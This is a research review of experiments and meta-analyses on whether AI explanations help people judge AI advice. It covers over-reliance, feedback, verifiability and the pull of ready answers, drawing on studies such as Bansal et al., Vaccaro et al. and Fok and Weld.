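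Most studies don't include such a test. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained AI outputs, with and without a language model's written description. The text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26 points. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. Much of the gain in trust appeared to come from people feeling that they understood more. But Truss and colleagues did not test whether people understood the charts better, and Chromik's results suggest that newcomers' ratings of their own understanding are a poor measure of it.

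Readers' satisfaction with an explanation can also differ from how well they feel they understand. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) had 80 students play patients of a simulated AI doctor. The AI doctor first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause of their symptoms, and several simulated weeks later changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease. One group received local explanations each week, with a chart of how probable each disease was. A second group was warned at the start, in a global explanation, that the system begins with the most likely diagnosis and so may be wrong at first. A third group received no explanation.

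The local explanations made students more satisfied around the time the diagnosis changed. The global explanation did not, even though it had described exactly this situation in advance. But at the end, both groups with explanations were more likely than the third group to say they understood why the system had changed its diagnosis. Alam and Mueller would have missed this effect of the global explanation if they had asked only about satisfaction.

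### Misread charts and faith in numbers

Training in data science does not prevent people from misreading explanations. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur and colleagues, examined how data scientists use two tools that show which inputs matter to a model. One was SHAP. The other builds generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each input so that people can look at each one on its own. Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about the problems they commonly meet, watched eleven others use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more. According to Jude's summary of the paper (2020), the main result was that the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. This is worrying because data scientists are supposed to find a model's faults before anyone else uses it.

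The charts take effort to read. One common SHAP chart shows a whole dataset at once, with a dot for each case. A dot's position shows how far an input pushed that case's output up or down, its colour shows whether the input's value was high or low, and crowded dots show where most cases lie. Truss and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that people often misjudge the size of the scores, confuse local explanations with global ones, or overgeneralise. A loan officer might see that income is the top factor overall and assume it was the reason for one applicant's rejection, when the actual reason was debt.

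*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared readers with and without AI training. The trained readers were 96 university students taking an AI course, and the others were 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of programming or AI. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary sentences, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed a row of numbers without labels.

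The numbers were Q-values, the system's estimates of how much reward each move would bring in the long run. The robot always made the move with the highest value, so if left had a value of 1.2 and right 3.4, it would go right. Even someone who knew this could not tell from the numbers why right was better, for instance whether a boulder was coming from the left.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but they ranked it as more intelligent. They took the numbers as a sign that it used an algorithm, although the same algorithm controlled all three robots. Many also thought the numbers would help them repair the robot if it failed. One student said, "I did not understand its methodology", but was impressed that it used calculations at all. Only a few guessed what the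 numbers were, although the students had recently taken exams on this type of AI.

People without AI training preferred the robot that announced its moves on four of the five measures, including confidence and understandability. They showed no clear preference on the fifth, intelligence. Some couldn't understand the numbers and took that as a sign of a higher intelligence, and one described a "mystery and aura" about them. People liked the announcements because the robot then did what it said it would do. This let them check that the robot was consistent, but not that its moves were sensible.

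The robot that gave reasons still ranked highest overall, so people did not simply prefer whichever robot looked most technical. Ehsan and colleagues required everyone to rank the robots without ties, which can make small preferences look larger. Nobody had to act on the explanations. The two groups differed in more than AI training, since one came from a university course and the other from a website for paid online tasks. In *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), Ehsan and Riedl warn that a dishonest designer could exploit people's faith in numbers by showing manipulated figures to win their trust.

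### What doctors and teachers look for

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked people what they would do with an explanation. In interviews that averaged 72 minutes, nine doctors and five computer-science teachers thought aloud while they looked at a mock-up of an AI system. The doctors' version recommended drug doses, and the teachers' version placed students in courses.

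Researchers distinguish the AI model from the explanation and the interface, but the doctors and teachers who took part used "AI system" for all of them, including the "contact us" button. If a doctor complains that the system doesn't fit the way they work, the developers may start changing the model when the problem is a missing link to the patient's records. The same confusion could affect trust questionnaires, which often refer to "the system" without specifying which part.

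Mansi and colleagues sorted the information people wanted into 12 kinds and the actions they would take with it into 60. Only a few of the 12 kinds concern how the model works, which is what AI explanations usually cover. People most often asked for outside sources to compare the advice with, such as practice guidelines, research papers or state teaching standards. They also wanted to know who had built the system, what other users had decided and why, and how the decision would affect patients or students. One doctor said it would carry more weight if a pain specialist rejected the AI's advice than if a doctor still in training did.

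Mansi and colleagues counted about 2,660 actions, of which 2,190 (82%) were mental, such as seeing new options, comparing the output with other knowledge or trusting the system more. Only 270 were real-world actions, such as calling a pharmacist, and 200 were within the software. Information about how to report a problem or get help led to the most real-world actions, followed by information about the effects on other people.

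Only some people found technical information useful. A figure for the model's accuracy would have encouraged one teacher to use the system. Another, faced with an accuracy of 95%, wondered what would happen to the 5% of students it got wrong. One doctor didn't mind if the developers had made a false assumption, as long as the system "still provides the right answer" and agreed with the doctor's own thinking. That doctor would be using personal judgement to check the explanation, which gives little protection when both the doctor and the AI are wrong.

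These are statements about what people would do with a static mock-up. A doctor who says they would compare a recommendation with the guidelines may not do so in a busy clinic. The total of 2,660 also depends on how the researchers divided up what people said, because a single remark could count as several actions.

### How closely people read

When people think aloud for an interviewer, they probably read more carefully than usual. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident that people may otherwise pay little attention to explanations. They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the factors behind the prediction as highlights, a bar chart or text.

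To catch careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations that told people to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation before giving a final answer.

People may have missed the hidden instruction for reasons other than carelessness. It appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already given the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so they had little to gain from reading on. The researchers later judged that they had hidden it too well. People who answered quickly were also no less accurate than those who took longer. Across all cases, people spent about half as much time on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They seem to look for reasons mainly when the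 advice surprises them, so they are unlikely to notice a bad explanation for advice they already agree with.

Eye-tracking, which researchers have used with dermatologists, can show where people look, but like reading time it does not show what they understood.

The explanations changed decisions even though people read so little. When the AI disagreed with them, people were more likely to switch to its answer if they saw text or a bar chart than if they saw no explanation. Among people without experience of AI, those who saw text switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and in 73.3% when it was wrong. The text made the AI more convincing without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with experience of AI were better at telling the difference with the same text, switching in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and in 36.9% when it was wrong, but the researchers did not statistically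 test these differences between groups.

None of these experiments shows that people would make better decisions if they understood explanations better. Shymanski and colleagues tested what people had learned, but gave them no advice to accept or reject in the test. Spillner and colleagues recorded whether people followed right and wrong advice, but not what they understood of the reasons. An experiment would have to measure both understanding and decisions in the same people to show whether those who understand an explanation are better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

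## Do explanations improve decisions beyond the AI's answer alone?

On average, explanations add little to the accuracy of people who already have the AI's answer. Some experiments seem to show a large benefit because they compare people who see advice with an explanation to people who have no AI, but most of that benefit comes from the advice.

Suppose doctors diagnose 65% of patients correctly on their own and 73% with an AI's advice and a heatmap explaining it. The heatmap might account for all eight points or none of them, or it might have lowered accuracy by a few points while the advice raised it by more. To find out, researchers need another group of doctors who see the same advice on the same patients without heatmaps. If that group also reaches 73%, the heatmaps did not improve accuracy.

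The two percentages come from a real experiment on predicting people's income, in which the AI alone was right 75% of the time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists it among several earlier experiments in which AI advice with explanations had made people more accurate. In all of them, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people using its advice. When an AI is that much better than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results, even an explanation that contains no information.

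### An AI as accurate as the people it advises

Bansal and colleagues (2021) therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People could then do better than the AI, but only by recognising some of its mistakes.

| Task | Cases per person | People alone, in pilot studies | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 85% | 84% |
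| Logic questions from a law-school admission test | 20 | 67% | 65% |

The experiment involved 1,626 people recruited online, with about 100 in each version of each task. Some worked alone, others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. One kind of explanation supported only the AI's answer. Another also supported the AI's second choice. In a review, for example, it might highlight the most positive words in one colour and the most negative in another. An "adaptive" version showed the support for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low.

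The highlights in the reviews came either from LIME, a method that scores how much each word influenced the AI's output, or from a researcher who picked out convincing phrases. No automated method produced sensible reasons for the law-school questions, so a researcher wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones.

People learned the correct answer after each case. In the review tasks, they also had a reason to try hard, because they earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right and could not reach that by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

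People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence score did not significantly improve their performance. For the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the answer.

The flat average combined two opposite effects. In the beer and law-school tasks, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception. Explanations there helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes.

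The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but accuracy did not rise significantly, because someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. The researcher's highlights did no better than the automated ones, although people liked them. In the beer task, 70% of those who saw the adaptive version with the researcher's highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and confidence score.

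Two features of the experiment limit its conclusions. People in the comparison group saw a confidence score, and some relied on it heavily. Of the 90 people who mentioned using the score in describing their approach, 27% had a cut-off below which they tended to distrust the AI. The experiment therefore tested whether reasons add anything to a confidence score, which is harder than adding something to a bare answer. Also, a researcher wrote the arguments in the law-school task without knowing how the AI reached its answers, so they could not have revealed a flaw in its reasoning. The automated highlights on the reviews were a fairer test of whether explanations can reveal such flaws.

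### The same pattern with a newer model

The AI in those tasks was weak by current standards. A November 2026 experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used a more capable language model, GPT-5.1, and showed no confidence scores. The participants, 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars, judged whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars using photographs, technical details and the model's advice, which was right 75% of the time. Three car experts had decided the correct answers beforehand. Half of the participants also saw the model's reasons in ordinary language.

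| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the first of these changes was statistically significant. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points because correct advice was three times as common as incorrect advice.

Explanations may have slightly improved people's judgement of when to follow the advice. People followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 9.9 percentage points without explanations (69.9% against 60.0%) and by 12.3 points with them (74.6% against 62.3%). But this 2.4-point increase could easily be due to chance, so the safest reading is that explanations mainly made people more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

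Following the AI's advice helped here because the AI was better at the task than the people. Even the group that saw the most information was right only 66.9% of the time, so everyone would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation. Across the experiment, people who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as to correct a mistake.

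The researchers also tested another kind of transparency by showing half of the participants the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, alongside its overall recommendation. When the two verdicts agreed, participants who saw them caught 25% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% among those who did not. People took the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed.

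### Averages across many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average. The experiments may measure accuracy, error or speed on quite different scales, so researchers first convert each result into a common unit. The usual choice in this field is Hedges' g, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of scores within them:

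g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and SD is the standard deviation of the two groups combined. J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that keeps small experiments from exaggerating the difference. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In the beer task, for example, average accuracy was 88% with explanations of the AI's answer and 89% without them, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points. Dividing the difference of −1 point by 5.5 gives a g of about −0.18. With about 200 people in the two groups, the small-sample correction J is so close to 1 that it doesn't change the rounded result.

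The most direct evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which combines the results of 33 studies where people chose between options, such as whether a review was genuine or fake. Explained advice improved accuracy by a g of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76) compared with no AI, but by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of advice without explanations. In the car-price experiment, where people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, a g of 0.09 would be about one percentage point.

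Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or reporting had distorted the result. Researchers often removed participants after the experiment had begun, or did not say how they had assigned people to groups. The benefit of explanations over advice alone was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

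Studies that compared explained advice with no AI did not show this pattern, and if anything the benefit was larger in those with a low risk of bias. The benefit of having an AI's advice therefore seems reliable, while the extra benefit of explanations is small and the evidence for it comes partly from weaker studies. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed influential factors, gave examples or described what would have changed the output.

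The small gain that Haag found may have come from people following more advice, most of which was right, as in the car-price experiment. It does not show that they became better at spotting errors.

### Better than people alone, worse than the best of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

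Synergy was positive (0.46) when people alone were better at the task than the AI, and negative (−0.54) when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment that used the same design for all three of its tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and that others may override the AI when it is right.

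Explanations made no significant difference to synergy, which averaged −0.25 in conditions with explanations and −0.21 in those without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. This comparison can't fully support that advice, because experiments with explanations may also have had different tasks, participants and AI systems from those without. Haag's comparison is stronger evidence because every study in it had its own comparison group.

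Most of those experiments used older AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone (0.53). The 171 effect sizes that could be compared with the AI's own performance again showed negative synergy (−0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers, so individual entries may contain errors. But the overall pattern is close to that of the 2024 analysis, and the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

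The new analysis also links explanations to larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Because that comparison is with people who had no AI, it doesn't show whether explanations add anything to the AI's answer. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in many ways. Better AI systems or tasks that are harder for people could produce the same result. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and do not treat them as evidence of cause and effect.

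### Does feedback make explanations useful?

An explanation may be hard to use at first but become useful with practice. Suppose an X-ray system tends to be wrong when its heatmap is bright near the edge of the image. Doctors can discover this only if they learn the true diagnoses. If they learn them after each patient, they may notice the pattern after a few dozen cases and begin to distrust such heatmaps.

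Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments didn't give people a chance to learn. They checked the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis for features that help people learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions with feedback.

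They then estimated synergy separately for studies with and without feedback. Each interval below is a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right.

| Conditions | Average synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and outcome feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

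Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. They found no sign that feedback was linked to higher synergy when people saw no explanations.

The evidence for this is weaker than the two averages suggest. The average for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero, so people in those conditions may not have achieved synergy. The estimated difference between the two rows is 0.60, but its credible interval runs from 0 to 0.94.

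A larger problem is that this comparison is between studies, because none of the 74 compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't. Studies with feedback may have had higher synergy because their tasks were easier to learn, or because people and the AI were more evenly matched. Berger and colleagues added each of the other factors from the original meta-analysis to their model alongside feedback, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But they could check only recorded factors, and 10 studies are too few to separate many influences.

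The experiment by Bansal and colleagues, one of the 74 studies, shows how such a comparison can mislead. Participants received feedback after every case. Those who saw explanations achieved synergy, which fits the argument, but those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score achieved about as much. Synergy can therefore occur alongside explanations and feedback even when the explanations contribute nothing to it.

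In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people learned from informative explanations. But everyone in the experiment also saw the correct answers, so we can't tell whether they would have learned less from the explanations without that feedback.

### An experiment that varied both

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021; final version 2024) varied feedback and explanations in the same experiment, which they ran twice with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They judged 12 couples, including two for practice, on their own and then went through the same couples again with an AI's predictions.

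Each person saw either no explanation, a global explanation of which factors most influenced the AI's predictions overall, or a local explanation of the particular prediction. Half of each group also learned, after judging each couple, whether the couple had gone on a second date. Because assignment was random, any systematic difference between the groups must come from the feedback or the explanations.

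Feedback increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first run and 0.27 in the second. Explanations had smaller, unreliable effects on that weight. Feedback reduced people's errors by only about 0.16 standard deviations in the first run and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the second. Explanations did not significantly reduce errors in either run.

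Ahn and colleagues found no sign that explanations improved trust or accuracy more when people also had feedback. This result counts against Berger and colleagues' argument, and it comes from a study design that can show cause and effect.

Feedback did so little for accuracy partly because it made people's reactions more extreme. Ahn and colleagues could see this because their version of the weight of advice tracks direction. If someone starts at 40% and the AI's estimate is 70%, a final answer of 90% overshoots the advice, while 20% goes against it. Feedback raised the share of answers that overshot from 8% to 21%, and the share that went against the advice from 3% to 7%. When people learned from feedback that following the AI had made their answer worse, they gave its advice less weight on the next couple of cases. That is a poor strategy when the AI is usually better, since a single bad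 result is little guide to the next case.

Speed dating may be an especially hard subject to learn from. A 70% prediction can be reasonable even if the couple never meet again, so people would need to see many outcomes to learn when the AI is unreliable, and they saw only 12. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when it is noisy or delayed, or when the information on screen does not predict the outcome. The experiment does not show whether explanations and feedback would work together over hundreds of cases in a more predictable task, such as reading X-rays for fractures.

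### Short tasks for small payments

Most of this evidence comes from people who used the AI system only during the experiment. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks spent 13 minutes on average and earned about $3.35. Those in the car-price experiment spent a median of 17 minutes and were paid a flat £2.50, so they earned nothing extra by checking the advice carefully. In experiments like these, a wrong answer costs participants a few cents at most, so they have little financial reason to spend time reading an explanation.

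Online workers may also respond differently from other people. In the 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI, they gained less from AI help than other participants did. This is another comparison between studies, so the difference might reflect the tasks they were given. Still, their results may not carry over to a hospital or a bank, where professionals could check an explanation more thoroughly or be too busy to read it.

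Researchers also choose the cases participants see. Bansal and colleagues kept only reviews with a clear right answer, and several experiments set the AI's error rate in advance. An office worker may face many ambiguous cases. Their AI may also rarely make mistakes, which gives them less practice at catching errors and less reason to look for them. Vaccaro and colleagues warned in 2024 that the tasks researchers study may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

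Average accuracy can also be a misleading measure in high-stakes jobs, because it counts every mistake equally. If an explanation helped a doctor catch one cancer they would otherwise have missed among hundreds of scans, the average would barely change, but a hospital might still want the explanation. An experiment with 30 cases per person would be unlikely to detect such a benefit.

Longer experience could make explanations more useful or lead people to stop reading them. Of the 10 studies with feedback that Berger and colleagues identified, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. A radiologist may use the same software for years but often learns the true diagnosis weeks later or not at all, so experience on the job may not teach them which explanations to distrust.

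## Why do people accept wrong advice, and when does an explanation help them catch it?

People often accept an AI's wrong answer even when it comes without any reasons. An explanation has to overcome this tendency to accept a ready-made answer. Researchers have offered four main accounts of when an explanation can help people catch the error, based on effort, verifiability, overload, and perceived competence and responsibility.

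### The pull of a ready answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia et al., 2026) reports five experiments on this effect, with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some participants also had access to a language model's answers. The researchers had chosen questions that the model nearly always got wrong. For example, it said that one character's car was a 2007 Fiat 500 and that this reflected her "practical and resourceful nature", but the car was a Toyota.

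In one of the experiments, "I don't know" responses fell from 44% among people without the AI to 3% among people with it. The fall was about as steep in another experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. Three of the experiments also measured accuracy. Among people with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were right without the AI and 9.2% with it. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

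People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as answering questions people would have left blank. The marking may have made the advice look more harmful than it was, because vague guesses could count as right. "A car" was accepted for the question about the Toyota, while the AI's more specific answer was not.

Whether these people behaved unreasonably depends on how one judges reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two standards. By the outcome-graded standard, relying on the AI is appropriate if its advice turns out to be right. By the strategy-graded standard, it is appropriate if the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knew. Suppose an AI is right 99.999% of the time and an unsure person 60% of the time. If the person follows the AI when it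 is wrong, they have over-relied by the first standard but chosen well by the second.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was usually wrong, their participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants did not know how the researchers picked the questions, and they may have expected the AI to be as reliable as it is on other simple facts. The experiments did not test whether "I don't know" answers become equally rare when the advice is usually right.

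### Checking only when it is cheap

One account of over-reliance is that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they stand to gain, and accept the advice if checking doesn't seem worthwhile. Suppose an AI is wrong on one question in five and each right answer pays 50 cents. Someone who checks every answer and corrects every mistake will earn an extra 10 cents per question on average. If each right answer pays one cent, the average gain is a fifth of a cent, too little to justify a minute of checking.

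Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea by giving 731 people mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named one exit as the true one and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot studies. Some people also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following it. Without the line, they had to solve the maze themselves to check the AI's answer.

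| Change | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of an easy one, with no explanation | Rose |
| Highlighted route added to an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted route added to a hard maze | Fell |
| Written directions instead of a highlighted route, in medium and hard mazes | Rose to about the level without an explanation |
| Highlighted route that turned blue after it crossed a wall, in a hard maze | Fell to 0% |
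| Bonus of 50 cents per right answer instead of 1 cent, in a hard maze | Fell |

The written directions ("left, up, right...") described the same kind of route as the highlighted line, but people had to match every word to a step in the maze. That extra work apparently cancelled the benefit. The 0% figure comes from only 15 people, but it suggests that people reject advice once they can easily see that it is wrong.

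In the last of the five experiments, people chose between a fixed reward for working with only the AI's answer and a lower reward for working with an explanation as well. After each choice, the software adjusted the lower reward to find the amount at which people had no preference between the two options. People gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. So they valued explanations most in the conditions where, according to the effort account, explanations are most useful.

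The mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong answer came with an explanation that showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong. Real systems rarely provide such explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that highlights on an image or a text, unlike a complete route through a maze, give incomplete information about how a system reached its output.

The effort account can explain part of what happened with the film questions. In some versions, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In one experiment, they asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 when no money was at stake. In all three experiments with payments, people with the AI were more accurate when money was at stake. Where the advice appeared automatically, for instance, accuracy rose from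 7% to 14%. Yet they said "I don't know" only 2% to 8% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% for people with the same payments and no AI. Either the payments were too small to justify much effort, or something besides effort made the advice attractive.

### Whether people can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can quickly confirm the answer. But suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to read all of it to check the classification, even if the highlights accurately show what influenced the AI.

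Mazes are like the Einstein question because a route is hard to find but easy to check. If the AI's route crosses a wall, people can see that it is wrong, but they still have to solve the maze to find the right exit.

Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations let this person recognise every right answer from the AI, they can accept those and work out the other 90% alone. Their accuracy then rises from 80% to 82% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80).

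On this account, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than many researchers assume. The sentence about Ulm would settle the question even if the AI had found the answer in some other way. But a heatmap on an X-ray cannot confirm that a patient has pneumonia. At best it can show the doctor that the AI had a bad basis for its diagnosis, and only if the heatmap is faithful.

Showing that advice rests on a bad basis is also a much weaker check than confirming that the answer is right. The heatmap may look fine when the diagnosis is wrong, or odd when it is right. Even if the heatmap doesn't mislead them, doctors who reject the advice still have to make the diagnosis from scratch, so they save no time.

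To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. All five tasks with such explanations produced human–AI synergy. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 produced no synergy. In the remaining three tasks, people also achieved synergy when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is clear, but it may partly reflect what the researchers expected to find, because the sorting required judgement and the results were already public.

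The account is also less useful when nobody can know the right answer at the time. For example, no explanation can let people verify that a loan applicant will default next year.

Verifiability and effort overlap, since an explanation that makes an answer easier to verify also saves work. Fok and Weld accept that partial help can be enough, such as a line showing 90% of the route through a maze. The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for highly motivated people. If lack of effort is the main problem, a large enough reward should lead people to make better use of many kinds of explanation. If verifiability matters most, a reward may make people work harder on the task, but it will not make an explanation more useful if the explanation gives them no way to check the answer.

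### Detail that hides the error

An explanation can also distract people from a mistake they would otherwise have noticed. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The model was a formula that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. It used only floor area and the number of bathrooms for some people, and eight features for others. Some people saw the formula, a global explanation of the model, while others saw only its predictions.

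The researchers picked apartments for which both formulas gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the software presented the model, not from the quality of its advice.

People who saw the two-feature model with its formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

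People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's largest mistakes. Its predictions were far too high for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. People could have spotted the problem by thinking about the formula, because it added the same amount for every extra bathroom, no matter how few people could live in the apartment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had kept people from noticing the odd layout. In another experiment, they showed some people a note pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of features. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This suggests that people could correct the price once they noticed something was strange, since the note did not explain the model or make its answer easier to verify.

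In another experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model, which is one of several ways to make people think before they see advice. Those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than similar groups in earlier experiments. Comparing groups from different experiments gives weaker evidence, but the result also fits the idea that people miss an error when the explanation takes up their attention first.

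### When reasons make the AI look competent

The fourth account is that people tend to read an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and that they may also come to feel that the result is more the system's responsibility than their own. Either belief would give them less reason to check the advice.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time. On average, people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one on 1.0 of the 12 cars and from a wrong answer to its right one on 0.6, so the advice made them slightly less accurate.

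After the task, people rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings were linked to switches from right to wrong answers. In their statistical model, each link has a coefficient that measures its strength with the other measured factors held constant. The strength of a path, or chain of links, is the product of its coefficients.

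| Path from perceived transparency to wrong switches | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through perceived competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility given to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

Among people who considered the AI equally competent and equally responsible, those who felt they understood it better made fewer wrong switches. But people who felt they understood it also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible, and both beliefs went with more wrong switches. Overall, people who felt they understood the AI made more wrong switches.

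These results are only weak evidence that explanations cause over-reliance. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who felt they understood. Seeing an explanation raised perceived transparency by a modest 0.192, so its implied effect on wrong switches through all these paths is only about 0.03 (0.192 × 0.173). The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong switches was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people who had already followed the AI may have called it competent, or responsible for the outcome, to justify doing so.

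Perceived transparency had almost the same overall link to switches from wrong to right answers (0.174). People who felt they understood the AI therefore seem to have followed its advice more, whether it was good or bad.

### What each account predicts

Several of these causes could operate at once, but the accounts lead to different expectations about which explanations will help.

| Account | An explanation should help people catch mistakes if... | Evidence against the account would be... |
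|---|---|---|
| Effort | it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone | an easily checked explanation that makes no difference in a hard task |
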